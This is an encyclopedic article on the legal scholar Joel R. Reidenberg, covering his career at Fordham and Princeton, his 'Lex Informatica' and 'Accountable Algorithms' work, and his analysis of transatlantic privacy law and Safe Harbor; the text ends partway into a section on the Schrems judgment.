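# Joel R. Reidenberg (1961–2020): career and work in information law

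## Education, legal practice, and teaching at Fordham and Princeton

Joel R. Reidenberg (1961–2020) was an American legal scholar who studied privacy and the regulation of the internet. He taught at Fordham Law School in New York from 1990 until his death, founded its Center on Law and Information Policy (CLIP), and was the first Microsoft Visiting Professor of Information Technology Policy at Princeton. His best-known work, the late-1990s article "Lex Informatica", is about how the design of computer networks imposes rules on users much as law does. Lawyers still read it, and almost twenty-five years after Reidenberg wrote it, *Lex Reformatica* (Katyal, 2022) introduced a Berkeley symposium on the article. Katyal took from it that governments are not the only rule-makers in an information society, because the people who design and configure a network also regulate its users.

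Much of his other writing compares the privacy laws of the United States and Europe, and his career ran between the two.

### American and European privacy law

Information law governs who may collect, use, share or own information. It includes privacy, data security and parts of intellectual property. The United States has followed a sectoral approach to privacy, regulating personal data industry by industry rather than through one general law. Congress wrote one statute for credit reports, for example, and another for school records. Which rule protects a fact about a person therefore depends on who holds it. Federal medical privacy rules cover a pharmacy's record of a prescription, but generally not a search company's record that the same customer looked up the same drug.

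European law centres on the person whose data is used. The European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995 required each member state to have a general law covering all businesses, and the General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced it in 2018, applies directly in every member state. In a profile from about 2008, Fordham News reported Reidenberg's view that Europeans treat privacy as a fundamental right, not a commodity. His example was Beacon, a Facebook programme that showed users' online purchases to other members. Through it, one man's fiancée learned that he had bought a diamond ring. Reidenberg thought it highly unlikely that a company would have introduced such a programme in Europe. He added that the buyer's credit card company would be mining the same purchase for marketing anyway, without the buyer knowing.

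In a 1996 book on American privacy law, Reidenberg and Paul Schwartz, now a law professor at Berkeley, argued that sectoral rules assume personal data stay in one context within one industry, when in practice companies use the data across industries. They were answering the usual defence of the sectoral approach, which is that lawmakers can fit each rule to a known harm and leave other businesses alone. In *A Tribute to Joel Reidenberg*, Schwartz (2021) considered their criticism still valid twenty-five years later.

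The gap also affects trade, because European law restricts the export of personal data to countries that do not protect it well enough. There was plenty of work for someone who could read both kinds of law and talk to officials on both sides, and Reidenberg's training suited him to it unusually well.

### Columbia, Paris and Washington

Reidenberg graduated from Dartmouth College in 1983 and from Columbia Law School in 1986. He described his path from law school to Paris in *A Tribute to Richard N. Gardner* (Reidenberg, 2019), a memorial essay for the diplomat who taught him public international law in his second year at Columbia. Gardner drew on his own government service in class, and Reidenberg was most struck by how law and policy work together. He wrote that this stayed with him for his entire career.

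Reidenberg was already interested in information technology and policy, a field that Gardner did not really know. Gardner encouraged him to pursue its international side. Through Gardner's contacts, Reidenberg met the head of a Paris think tank on the global information economy, where he could work on intellectual property. Gardner also volunteered to recommend him to the Sorbonne and to write to friends in Paris law firms. Reidenberg thought his career would have been very different without that help.

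Reidenberg received a diploma from the Sorbonne in 1987. He earned the doctorate in law that biographies list next to his Columbia degree from the Université de Paris I (Panthéon-Sorbonne) in 2003, when he had been teaching at Fordham for thirteen years.

From 1987 to 1990 he practised law with Debevoise & Plimpton, a New York firm. He worked in Washington, in the firm's international telecommunications group, as Fordham University's *Joel R. Reidenberg* (2018) records. Stewart Dresner, who founded the information service Privacy Laws & Business, later asked him why he had left for a university. Dresner gave the answer in Privacy Laws & Business' *Professor Joel R. Reidenberg 1961 – 2020*: the new career was more interesting, and an academic was in a better position to advance privacy. (Dresner remembered meeting him in late 1986, already an attorney. Reidenberg's own résumé has him joining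 the firm the following year.)

### Fordham

When Fordham hired Reidenberg in 1990, his field hardly had a name. A Fordham faculty member told Schwartz that the school had just hired someone in Schwartz's field, and guessed that it was called "database protection." Schwartz had studied German law and Reidenberg French law. The two went out for Chinese food that day and later wrote two studies of privacy law together for the European Commission.

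Sources differ on when Reidenberg started at Fordham. Fordham Law School's *Joel Reidenberg (1961-2020)* gives his years of service as 1990 to 2020. Lambert and Kottke, in *Influential Law Professor on Privacy in the Digital Age Dies at 59*, an article for Fordham's student newspaper, say that he became a professor there in 1997, but they also credit him with thirty years of teaching, which fits only the 1990 date.

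In the mid-1990s, Reidenberg spent a sabbatical among computer scientists, during which he first met Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher who later moved to Columbia. Bellovin (2020) recalled in *In Memoriam* that Reidenberg visited his department at Bell Labs Research "around 1995 or 1996". Fordham's biographies call the host AT&T Laboratories–Public Policy Research. The names probably differ because AT&T split its research arm in 1996 and kept part of it as AT&T Labs. Bellovin was doing little on law and policy at the time, but Reidenberg noticed his interest and began inviting him to events at Fordham a decade later.

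Samantha Vaughan, who graduated in 1996 and became chief privacy officer of Verisk, told an audience at Fordham that Reidenberg held classes in a computer lab because he wanted students to experience the internet in a tangible way (Morales, 2024, *At Reidenberg Lecture, FTC Director Samuel Levine Explores the Future of Consumer Protection*). As an exercise, a later class collected information about Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia from the web.

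CLIP, which Reidenberg founded in 2005 and led as academic director, gave this work a permanent base. Its staff published reports, testified before legislators and ran conferences. It also held monthly roundtables, where academic experts met practitioners from the New York region. Most participants were senior, but Bellovin could bring his students if he told Reidenberg that they had something relevant to say. One, a doctoral student, met Reidenberg at a roundtable and later wrote a paper with him.

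He also created Fordham's LL.M. in intellectual property and information law (an LL.M. is a master's degree, usually for people who already have a law degree), directed the school's LL.M. programme, and set up a joint degree with the Université de Paris-Sorbonne. He co-founded the Samuelson-Glushko Intellectual Property and Information Law Clinic, where students work on real legal problems under supervision. Norton (2020), in *Celebrating a Lasting Legacy*, calls his part in the clinic "a key role". Ron Lazebnik, the clinic's director, said in the Fordham Law News obituary that the clinic would likely not exist without Reidenberg's energy.

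In 2015 Reidenberg and Olivier Sylvain, a Fordham colleague, developed a four-credit survey course on information law. Fordham describes it as among the first such courses in most of the country. Reidenberg had already taught a narrower course on information privacy, which Pablo Palazzi, a student from Argentina, took around 1999. Palazzi also worked as his research assistant, studying privacy in Latin American countries, and went on to practise privacy law in Argentina.

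Reidenberg also helped run the university for several years. He chaired its faculty committee on technology and served as president of the faculty senate. Fordham then made him associate vice president for academic affairs and associate chief academic officer. Fordham News announced that the appointment would start on 1 July, probably in 2008, since he had been on the faculty for eighteen years. He gave up his senate seat and regular law school duties for the full-time post, but kept teaching one class a year and continued his research at CLIP, saying that he needed both to stay current as a senior administrator. Schwartz remembered that he worked from an office on the Rose Hill campus in the Bronx.

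Reidenberg became the Stanley D. and Nikki Waxberg Chair in Law in 2010, according to Lambert and Kottke. The Waxbergs had left the money for the chair in their wills, and he was its first holder. In 2023, Fordham gave the chair to its second holder, the criminal law scholar Bennett Capers (Rizvic 2023, *Fordham Law Celebrates New Faculty Chairs*).

CLIP, which Reidenberg founded, has continued since his death. Fordham CLIP describes a programme of research, conferences and workshops on privacy, cybersecurity, intellectual property and internet governance. Its law students have also taught children about online safety in New York public schools. The centre still has ties to France. In April 2026 it presented a talk by Arnaud Latil of Sorbonne University with Fordham's Center on European Union Law and a student society. According to Fordham Law School's *EU Tech Regulation* (2026), his subject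 was the European Union's risk-based approach to cybersecurity, under which legal duties vary with the level of risk.

### Princeton

Reidenberg held Princeton's Microsoft professorship for one academic year, 2013–2014. TalksOnLaw's *Prof. Joel Reidenberg* notes that he held it at the Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) and taught in the computer science department.

After that year he stayed on at CITP as a visiting research collaborator while holding his chair at Fordham. He also taught undergraduates at Princeton's school of public affairs, then called the Woodrow Wilson School. His course, "Cybersecurity, Law, Technology and Policy", ran several times and was very popular, according to CITP's *Joel Reidenberg*.

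He used Princeton, as he used CLIP, to bring together people who would not otherwise have met. In 2014 he moderated a panel there on judging technology and invited Denny Chin, a federal appeals court judge. The panel discussed the difficulty of applying old statutes to new technology, since what Congress intended half a century ago, when it was thinking of broadcast television, may offer little guidance on streaming or cloud storage. They also discussed whether what counts as an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment changes as tracking devices improve. *Federal Judge Denny Chin Speaks at First Annual Reidenberg Lecture* (Degregorio, 2021) reports Chin's later remark that Reidenberg had helped introduce him and many other judges to information and data law.

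### The Berkeley award, his death and the tributes

The Berkeley Center for Law & Technology gave Reidenberg its Privacy Award on 14 March 2019. He accepted it by video. The center cited his scholarship, his "innovative policy entrepreneurship" and his support for others in the field. In 2013 he had given the Berkeley law school's annual privacy lecture, on data access and retention in Europe and the United States.

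The privacy scholar Ari Waldman then organised an event at Fordham to celebrate Reidenberg's work. It was planned for late March 2020 but postponed because of the pandemic. Reidenberg died of leukemia on 21 April 2020, aged 59. According to Norton, he was drafting a book at the time. More than a decade earlier, he had told Fordham News that he was writing one about the struggle between democratic law-making and the technologists who had written the internet's first rules.

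Friends, colleagues and employers wrote the tributes to Reidenberg, so their judgments of his place in the field need support from elsewhere. The tributes are better evidence of what he did for particular people. Sylvain credited Reidenberg with getting him his job at Fordham and helping him find what he wanted to study. Thomas Norton, the executive director of CLIP, was thinking of dropping out of law school when he was a first-year student on a summer internship at the centre. Reidenberg talked him into staying and offered him a full-time position so that he could earn money while he finished. Norton also wrote that Reidenberg invited students to be his co-authors and took them to Washington when he testified before Congress.

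Reidenberg commented on Bellovin's legal writing, including a paper still in draft in April 2020. When Bellovin cited an old book on privacy, Reidenberg explained how it fit into the work of its time and pointed him to other writers of the 1960s whom Bellovin had never heard of. Bellovin spent his 2018–2019 sabbatical at Fordham Law School, hoping to work closely with him.

Omer Tene, a privacy lawyer who knew Reidenberg for years, saw him above all as someone who introduced people to each other across countries and professions. In *A farewell to Joel Reidenberg*, Tene wrote that Reidenberg's former students and protégés had become judges, professors, regulators and chief privacy officers in at least a dozen countries. Reidenberg also advised Data & Society, a New York research institute, from its beginning, and CITP called him a mentor to many people there in its notice.

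Schwartz, a friend for thirty years, recalled how much the growth of the field delighted Reidenberg. At one meeting of the Privacy Law Scholars Conference, the two looked into a hotel breakfast room that held several hundred professors, officials and lawyers. Reidenberg asked whether Schwartz remembered when they had been the only privacy law scholars in the country. He was joking and exaggerating, since he knew of the field's pioneers from the 1960s. Schwartz also credits him with encouraging younger scholars as the field grew.

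Fordham founded an annual lecture in his memory a year after his death. Fordham Law School's *The First Annual Reidenberg Lecture* (2021) announced Judge Chin as the first speaker, on 29 April 2021, followed by a panel of privacy scholars. One of the panellists, Daniel Solove of George Washington University, said Reidenberg was writing about the European Union's approach to privacy before anybody in the United States cared about it. Another, Margot Kaminski of the University of Colorado, said he combined high theory with detailed, usable law, which she thought rare in legal research.

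The lecture series continues. Julie Brill, then Microsoft's chief privacy officer, spoke in 2022, and Samuel Levine, who directed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, spoke in 2024. A later lecture covered data protection in Brazil. The sixth, held nearly thirty years after "Lex Informatica", was on technology, privacy and the future of law.

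## Rules made by technology: Lex Informatica and Accountable Algorithms

### A law merchant for networks

Medieval merchants who travelled between fairs and ports met a different law in almost every place. Over time they developed trading customs of their own, which lawyers call Lex Mercatoria, or the law merchant. These customs did not depend on the local ruler, and they gave strangers some assurance of fair dealing. Reidenberg (1997), in *Lex Informatica*, compared internet users with those merchants. A message could cross several countries with conflicting laws on speech, privacy and copyright, but the network's technical rules applied wherever the network reached. (Fordham's record dates the article to 1997, when that volume of the Texas Law Review began. The issue came out in February 1998.)

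The article starts from the idea of a default rule, which applies unless someone changes it. Governments had long set the defaults for information, such as who owns a text and who may speak. Reidenberg argued that network designs, technical standards and software settings set defaults too, and that even a user's own preferences create local ones. He called all these technical rules together Lex Informatica, and compared them with legal rules point by point:

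| | Legal rules | Lex Informatica |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The state | Technologists |
| Jurisdiction | A physical territory | The network |
| Customization | Contract | Configuration of the system |
| Enforcement | Mainly courts, after a breach | Automatic, by the system itself |

Customization and enforcement matter most in practice. Two parties can contract out of a legal default, but they have to negotiate, and if one breaks the agreement, the other may have to sue. Changing a software setting can take one click, and the program then applies the new rule every time.

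Users can change some technical rules but not others. If a browser stores tracking files until its user switches them off, the rule is adjustable. Without that switch, the rule would be fixed for anyone who used the browser. The same distinction exists in law, where people can contract out of some rules but not others. In software, the designer decides which rules users can change.

*Regulation by Software* (Grimmelmann, 2005) shows a weakness in the comparison with legal defaults. People can often ignore a legal default because it has no effect until one of them takes legal action. A program applies its rule whether or not anyone wants it to, and people can at most undo the result. Grimmelmann added that people may be unable to work out what a program forbids, and that a small fault can break it completely. He therefore thought software was well suited to running online auctions, which have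 simple rules, and worried more about using it to stop people copying digital media.

### What governments can do about design

Reidenberg wanted governments to move from direct regulation towards influencing technical design, and he listed six ways to do it. Officials can publicly press companies to solve a problem. They can take part in the bodies that write technical standards, fund development, or use their purchasing power. They can regulate behaviour, for instance by making companies liable for a harm so that the companies design their systems to avoid it. They can also regulate the standards themselves.

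Two of his examples show how different the results can be. The first, the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS), was a format for labelling web pages, developed in the mid-1990s by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. Congress had just tried to keep indecent material from children with a criminal law, and the Supreme Court struck down its main provisions in 1997. PICS instead let a publisher or an outside group attach labels to a page, such as a score for violence. Software on the reader's computer blocked the page if its labels exceeded the limits the reader had set. One family could block what another allowed, and two countries with different laws on speech could use the same system.

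The other example is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994. Digital switches and services such as call forwarding had made telephones harder to tap, so Congress required telephone companies to build networks that let them isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to investigators with legal authority. The act did not let police dictate a particular design, and industry bodies wrote the detailed standard. Telephone customers could not change this feature, whereas readers could change the settings of a PICS filter.

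Jonathan Weinberg, a law professor who studied internet ratings, objected that rating systems are skewed against speech. Simple categories cannot account for context, so a war report and a violent game may get similar scores. Parents who want to be safe will also block pages without labels, and many small publishers will never label theirs. Reidenberg replied that PICS let anyone issue labels, so readers could choose a rater who shared their values. This answers the complaint about one biased rater, but it does much less for the unlabelled publisher and assumes that many raters will take the trouble. Microsoft's Internet Explorer came with one rating system installed, and parents had to find and add any others.

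Few web publishers labelled their pages with PICS. In 2009 W3C replaced it with a newer labelling standard, which was also little used.

Its privacy successor, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), did not last either. W3C adopted it in 2002 and retired it in 2018. A website described its data practices in a code that browsers could read and compare with the user's preferences. Internet Explorer used a short version to decide which cookies to block, but could not check whether a site's code was accurate. In 2010 researchers at Carnegie Mellon, including Lorrie Cranor, who had led the work on P3P, found errors in the short codes of about a third of some 33,000 websites. Google's code was a sentence stating that it was not a P3P policy, and the browser let its cookies through. P3P lacked the automatic enforcement that Reidenberg had counted among the strengths of technical rules, since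 a website could publish one policy and follow another. He later worked on software that reads ordinary privacy policies and does not depend on companies' cooperation in the same way.

### Lessig and the later revisions

Most people know the idea from Lawrence Lessig's book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), which made "code is law" a slogan. Grimmelmann calls "Lex Informatica" the most important intellectual precursor of Lessig's popular version, and Katyal describes Reidenberg's theory as the backbone of the book. Reidenberg also drew on Lessig, whose 1996 work he cites in the article and whom he thanks. Lessig credited William Mitchell, an architect who wrote about digital cities, with the remark that code is cyberspace's law. Given what Lessig and Mitchell had already published, the law professor Margot Kaminski goes too far when she calls Reidenberg "the first to say that architecture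 mattered", in a passage Katyal quotes. Reidenberg has a better claim to being the first to compare technical and legal rules systematically.

Lessig and Reidenberg also drew different lessons. Lessig divided the forces that regulate people into law, social norms, markets and architecture, and he treated software as a kind of architecture. In *From Lex Informatica to the Control Revolution*, Cohen (2021) finds this scheme memorable but flat. In her account, Lessig described a struggle between code and law over empty territory, whereas Reidenberg, who knew both European and American regulation, focused on the points where officials could intervene while engineers were still writing standards. She thinks neither text prepared lawyers for what came later. For example, if a court orders a company to change an algorithm that keeps learning from data, it is hard to define continuing compliance.

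Katyal is less favourable on this point, writing that the article in a sense typified and inspired the early distrust of internet regulation. Cohen's reading fits the text better, because much of the article is about what governments can do. But Katyal is right that Reidenberg preferred indirect influence, and she can point to two decades of weak regulation. Her essay, which dates from 2022 and appeared on the preprint server arXiv in January 2026, proposes five principles for what she calls Lex Reformatica: reform the underlying infrastructure, recognise the harm that too little regulation does to civil rights, treat design as a matter of justice, examine how public and private rule-making mix, and act before harm occurs.

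She draws the principles from other scholars' articles, and some of the cases they discuss illustrate the theory. Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates, required users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and family status. American law generally protects websites from liability for what users post, but a federal appeals court denied the site full protection because it had required the answers. G.S. Hans would go further and hold companies responsible for such design choices, even their drop-down menus. This is close to what Reidenberg meant by regulating behaviour to change design.

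Ifeoma Ajunwa applies Lex Informatica to artificial intelligence (AI) software that scores video interviews with job applicants. Under ordinary discrimination law, a rejected applicant has to find out that something went wrong before she can complain, which is difficult when the software is secret. Ajunwa proposes building the existing federal guidelines on employee selection into how interview data is collected and used, so that a check takes place before anyone is rejected.

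Neither proposal settles who should have the authority to write such rules. Standards committees and software companies, unlike parliaments, generally don't answer to voters. Reidenberg noticed this problem of democratic legitimacy in 1998 but left it open. Twenty-three years later, Hannah Bloch-Wehba, another of Katyal's authors, found that American law had made little progress on it. Her study of how platforms remove content also complicates Reidenberg's fairly clear distinction between state rules and technical ones. Police press platforms to remove material, and the platforms' monitoring systems then supply the police with evidence. A rule that looks like a company's own may therefore be partly the government's, though it was made without the procedures a government would have to follow.

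### Why publishing the code is not enough

Even if everyone accepts a rule, people subject to it may want to know whether a computer really applied it to them. Reidenberg took up that narrower problem with six co-authors, most of whom he knew through his time at Princeton: Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey, Solon Barocas, Edward Felten, David Robinson and Harlan Yu. The University of Pennsylvania Law Review published their article, *Accountable Algorithms*, in 2017. The final draft (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) credits the central cryptographic method to Kroll's 2015 dissertation, so it was not Reidenberg's invention. The article's wider argument, that accountability has to be part of a system's design from the start, is close to that of "Lex Informatica".

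"Accountable Algorithms" argues that publishing source code, the instructions that programmers write, is neither sufficient nor necessary, though it is the usual remedy for secret software. Experts often cannot predict from code what a program will do, and computer scientists have proved that no general method can answer every such question. With machine learning, in which a program derives its decision rule from data, the code may reveal only how the program learns, not the rule it produced. Some systems update that rule after every decision, so a published version is out of date at once.

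The problem is clearest in lotteries. Kroll and colleagues pointed out in a summary for a Yale conference that even if an agency publishes fair code for drawing names at random, nobody can tell from the code whether the agency ran it once or ran it many times and announced the result it liked. A computer can try thousands of draws in a few minutes.

Publication can also do damage. Tax cheats would learn which entries on a return attract an audit, and an applicant's medical or financial records may be confidential by law. Outsiders can test a system by feeding in cases and watching the results, which keeps this information confidential but reveals less than examining the system's design.

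"Accountable Algorithms" seeks to establish procedural regularity, meaning that an automated system applied the same rule, fixed in advance, to everyone. It argues that publication is unnecessary because three tools can provide evidence of such regularity while the rule and the data stay secret.

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The agency takes a file, such as a program, and computes a short string of characters and a separate opening key from it. It publishes the string and keeps the file and the key. Nobody can work out the file from the string. If the agency later reveals the file and the key, anyone can check that they match the string, and the agency cannot in practice produce a different file that also matches. So the agency cannot rewrite its rule after seeing who has applied. It could still refuse to reveal the file and key, or the file could turn out to be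 nonsense.

A zero-knowledge proof deals with that weakness. It lets someone prove a statement about secret information without revealing the information. For example, a saleswoman could prove that she had paid enough tax on her sales without disclosing her prices. For an automated decision, the agency publishes three commitments: *A* to the decision rule, *B* to the facts of one person's case, and *C* to the result. It then proves that rule *A*, applied to facts *B*, gives result *C*. If the same *A* appears in every case, everyone faced the same rule.

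Verifiable randomness is used for decisions that involve chance. The program computes all its "random" choices by a fixed method from one random number, called a seed. Anyone who has the seed can repeat the process and get the same result. The seed must come from a source that the agency cannot control, such as a public throw of dice, or from a mixture of several sources.

### The visa lottery

"Accountable Algorithms" applies its design to the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the State Department selected people for up to 50,000 American residence visas a year. The department grouped applicants by country of birth and put each group in random order. A statutory formula determined how many to take from the top of each list. Some applicants suspected that the government favored its friends, and winners could face reprisals at home from people who thought they had worked for American agencies.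 In the 2012 lottery, programming errors led the department to announce incorrect results.

Publishing everything would not have helped, because the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. Many applicants also did not want others to know that they had applied. Replacing names with numbers would have protected their privacy, but an official could then have assigned a winning number to a favoured person after the draw.

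In the redesigned lottery, the department publishes a commitment to its software well before the draw. It also commits to a random number of its own before anyone applies, and to the application data once applications close. Officials then draw a second random number at a public ceremony. The software combines both numbers with a code computed from each application and uses the result to order the applicants. The department cannot steer the draw through its own number because it chose that number before it knew the applicants or the public number. It also cannot gain anything by shuffling the applications, because each one's place depends on its contents. Finally, the department publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, run on the committed applications, produced the announced winners.

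An applicant could then check the draw without seeing anyone else's application. A court could also order the department to open the commitments, to confirm that the software follows the statute.

"Accountable Algorithms" acknowledges a remaining gap in a footnote. The proof covers the applications that the department put into the lottery, which may not be the ones that people sent. An official could add invented applicants and give their places to anyone he liked. Closing the gap requires further methods, which researchers have developed for electronic voting.

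### What the proofs leave out

Procedural regularity does not make a rule good. A government could commit to a cruel or discriminatory rule, apply it to everyone and prove that it had done so. The tools also have to be built into the system from the beginning, and they can be too slow for some uses.

Machine learning makes it harder to decide what a proof should show, because no programmer wrote the rule. Someone must first choose a property to test, for example that a loan decision would stay the same if the applicant's sex were different. A proof can cover that property, but other data may stand in for sex. A hiring program that rewards long tenure can disadvantage women without using sex at all, because women who leave work to have children lower women's average tenure. "Accountable Algorithms" leaves it to policymakers to decide which kind of fairness to require, but advises making the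 choice early. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a firefighters' promotion test because black and Hispanic candidates did worse on it. The court did not object to designing a fair test beforehand, and the paper infers that correcting an algorithm's results afterwards is legally riskier than designing it well.

Cryptographers have since extended zero-knowledge proofs to large machine-learning models. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented zkLLM, which could prove in under fifteen minutes that a language model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) had computed its output correctly. A 2025 paper on another system, zkPyTorch, reported about 150 seconds for each word or word fragment from a model with 8 billion parameters. That is far too slow for a busy chatbot, but the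 models that score loan applications are usually much smaller. These proofs show that a particular model produced a particular output but, as in 2017, not whether the model treats people fairly.

Frank Pasquale, a law professor who had earlier called for more openness in automated scoring, thinks that technical checks can distract from larger questions. His essay *Odd Numbers*, published in Real Life, discusses research on algorithmic accountability in general and does not mention *Accountable Algorithms*. His example is facial recognition, which made more mistakes with black faces. Engineers can correct the error rate, but the corrected system is better at tracking black people, whom the police already watch more closely. Pasquale wants the public to be able to decide that nobody should build such a system. He also asks to whom its makers are accountable, since engineers will tend to answer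 a complaint by collecting more data.

"Accountable Algorithms" had already conceded that a consistent rule may be a bad one, so Pasquale does not refute it. His point has more force against a government or company that offers a proof of consistency when people are asking whether it should use the system at all. The visa lottery does not raise this problem, because Congress had passed the rule and people doubted only whether officials followed it. Few private systems have rules with that kind of authority.

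Reidenberg returned to the question of authority the same year in *Digitocracy* (2017), a short column for computer scientists that is gloomier than "Lex Informatica". He wrote that networks had weakened states' sovereignty, public oversight of government and respect for law. When a storage company such as Dropbox chose how to encrypt files, it also decided whether investigators with a lawful order could read them. Governments, too, used technology to escape control. He cited police in Oakland, California, who had located thousands of mobile phones without a judge's approval. He added that hackers could now impose their own choices on everyone else.

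His remedy, Digitocracy, was a new system of checks and balances among states, companies and individuals. In his column for Communications of the ACM, he gave examples of how they could restrain one another. Apple had refused to help the FBI unlock encrypted data, and Edward Snowden had exposed government surveillance, though Reidenberg also noted reports that the leaks had endangered British agents. National governments would restrain companies that went too far. He expected the boundaries to come from ideas such as federalism and subsidiarity, the principle that the most local competent body should decide. He did not explain in the column who would settle a conflict between a platform and a state, or why a company that answers to its shareholders should count as a check on behalf of the public. He was preparing a book on the subject for Yale University Press, probably the one he was still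 drafting when he died.

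## Comparing privacy laws and advising governments

### Two studies for the European Commission

In the 1990s the European Commission, which proposes and enforces European Union laws, hired Reidenberg and Paul Schwartz to write two studies of privacy law. The first covered the United States, because European law was about to restrict data exports and officials needed to know what American law required.

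Schwartz and Reidenberg measured American law against four elements of European law: duties on whoever handles personal data, openness about how they use it, extra protection for sensitive facts, and enforcement with independent oversight. They examined government and several industries, looking at what companies did as well as what the law required. Company practices were hard to study because, according to their finding, which Schwartz quotes, businesses were reluctant to risk embarrassment by exposing their practices to the public. An average citizen often had no way to learn who was circulating information about her, or why. The sectoral approach left some data without any rule, and even where a rule existed, people could not easily tell that a company had broken it.

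In the resulting book, *Data Privacy Law* (1996), they recommended a federal data protection agency. According to Privacy Laws & Business, the agency was meant to help people exercise their rights and to keep up with new technology. David Aaron, a former under secretary of commerce, raised an argument against such a body at a congressional hearing in 2001 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The EU Data Protection Directive*). He said that the United States had considered a comprehensive privacy programme in the 1970s and concluded that it might itself threaten people's privacy. Congress never created the agency, but California's voters created a state one in 2020.

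In the second study, published in 1998, the two men compared how four European countries regulated online services. Reidenberg covered France and Belgium, and Schwartz covered Germany and the United Kingdom. They found that the countries disagreed about when information concerns an "identifiable" person, which decides whether privacy law applies. For instance, a number that identifies a computer but not its user might be subject to privacy law in one country but not in another. The countries also differed on what a company had to tell people before collecting their data.

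They mainly recommended combining legal rules with technical arrangements that would make compliance efficient and unobtrusive. They also wanted data protection officials to have a political say in decisions about network infrastructure. This was close to the argument of "Lex Informatica", which Reidenberg was publishing around the same time.

Schwartz thinks the differences they found were evidence for replacing the 1995 directive with a directly binding regulation. The study is weaker evidence than he suggests. Member states had until October 1998 to put the directive into national law, and nine of them missed the deadline, so the study mostly described older laws and could not show that the directive had failed. When the Commission proposed the regulation in 2012, it could point to more than a decade of uneven practice.

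### Safe Harbor

Adequacy is the European Union's test of whether a foreign country protects personal data well enough to receive it from Europe. The United States was likely to fail it, and neither side wanted to cut off airline bookings and credit card payments. Aaron therefore negotiated an arrangement called Safe Harbor, which the Commission approved in July 2000 over the European Parliament's objections.

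An American company could join by publicly promising to follow seven principles. For example, it had to tell people why it was collecting their data, let them refuse some uses, and let them see and correct the data it held. The company certified its compliance to the Department of Commerce. If it broke its promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, could take action against it for deception.

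Reidenberg analyzed Safe Harbor for Privacy Laws & Business, which had won a European Commission contract in 1999 to assess several countries' laws. In "E-Commerce and Trans-Atlantic Privacy" (Houston Law Review, 2001), he called the agreement a weak and seriously flawed solution. He argued that contracts and technical measures might reduce the conflict, but that only an international treaty was likely to last. He made much the same case to a House subcommittee on 8 March 2001.

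Reidenberg first objected that the FTC might not have the power to enforce Safe Harbor. Congress had given the agency authority over unfair and deceptive practices to protect the American public. Reidenberg found nothing in the statute or its history about protecting foreign consumers to help American exporters, and in 1941 the Supreme Court had refused to let the FTC expand its jurisdiction without new legislation. He also doubted that the FTC would keep its promise to give priority to European complaints, since it had not aggressively enforced one of the main American privacy statutes.

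He also thought that the Department of Commerce had misled the Europeans about compensation. In a memorandum to the Commission, the department said that victims could sue under American privacy torts, the civil wrongs for which a court can award damages. But no American court had applied these torts to the ordinary processing of personal data. The department relied in part on the tort of using someone's name or likeness without permission, and courts in Ohio, Illinois and Virginia had rejected that claim in disputes over customer data.

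The arrangement's scope was narrow too. Banks and telephone companies could not join, because the FTC has no authority over them. The directive also applied a European country's own law when a foreign company used equipment there. Reidenberg argued that a website always uses its visitor's computer, so European law, rather than Safe Harbor, would govern much of online commerce. Aaron replied that he had raised a similar theory about cookies with Commission officials, who were "rather horrified" by what it might mean for taxation. Europe's national data protection authorities nevertheless adopted the theory in 2002.

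Aaron defended Safe Harbor as a bargain in which the Americans accepted high standards and the Europeans accepted self-regulation, with companies setting and enforcing their own privacy standards. Only about 27 organisations had joined by the hearing, which he attributed to the complexity of the rules. The privacy manager of Hewlett-Packard, which had joined, added that businesses had seen the final terms only in November and might need a year to prepare. Some witnesses found the arrangement too strict and others found it meaningless, which Aaron took as a sign that the negotiators had got it about right. But both criticisms could be right, since rules can burden honest companies and still be hard to enforce against the rest.

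His better argument was that companies needed some lawful way to move data. Reidenberg answered that several European countries had restricted exports for more than twenty years, and that large American companies had coped by reaching understandings with national regulators. That answer does not fit easily with his written warning that Safe Harbor would make it easier to block data flows, because regulators could now see which companies had not joined.

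The Cato Institute's *Safe Harbor or Stormy Waters*, from the same year, also described the arrangement's survival as in doubt. Reidenberg expected European governments to come under great pressure to suspend it once they had all put the directive into law, and he called its approval a "transitory political success". Safe Harbor lasted fifteen years, and its membership passed 4,000. The law professor Richard Peltz-Steele credits Safe Harbor and related agreements with an uneasy peace that let commerce and innovation continue largely unhindered. Congress also addressed the doubt about jurisdiction in 2006 by giving the FTC clear authority to protect foreign consumers from misconduct in the United States.

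He was more accurate about compliance. In 2004 he worked with researchers at the University of Namur in Belgium, led by Jan Dhont, on a study for the Commission of how Safe Harbor was working. They compared the published privacy policies of a sample of members with the principles and found that many policies did not fully incorporate them. They also found little sign of active enforcement. Reidenberg was hardly neutral by then, but the policies were public, so others could check the comparison. The Commission kept the arrangement, and the FTC did not bring its first Safe Harbor cases until 2009.

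In its place, he wanted Congress to turn the privacy guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which the United States had accepted in the early 1980s, into enforceable law. He then wanted governments to negotiate a privacy treaty through the World Trade Organization. Edolphus Towns, a congressman from New York, worried that this might not happen in his lifetime, and Reidenberg guessed that it would take a couple of years. Aaron thought it would be very hard to agree on privacy in an organisation of about 140 members that might include China. No such treaty followed. The European Union has instead combined trade deals with adequacy decisions for individual countries, including Japan in 2019. Schwartz sees this as a belated answer to the tension between trade and privacy law that Reidenberg had identified in 1993.

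### The Schrems judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Safe Harbor on 6 October 2015. Norton and Privacy Laws & Business write that the court endorsed Reidenberg's arguments, and Schwartz writes that it confirmed his analysis. The judgment does not mention him, but the court does not usually cite scholars. The court's reasons only partly overlap with his.

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had complained to the Irish data protection authority that Facebook's Irish company was sending his data to the United States. Edward Snowden had just revealed how much such data American intelligence agencies could obtain. The authority refused to investigate because it considered itself bound by the Commission's approval of Safe Harbor, and an Irish court asked the Court of Justice whether it was.

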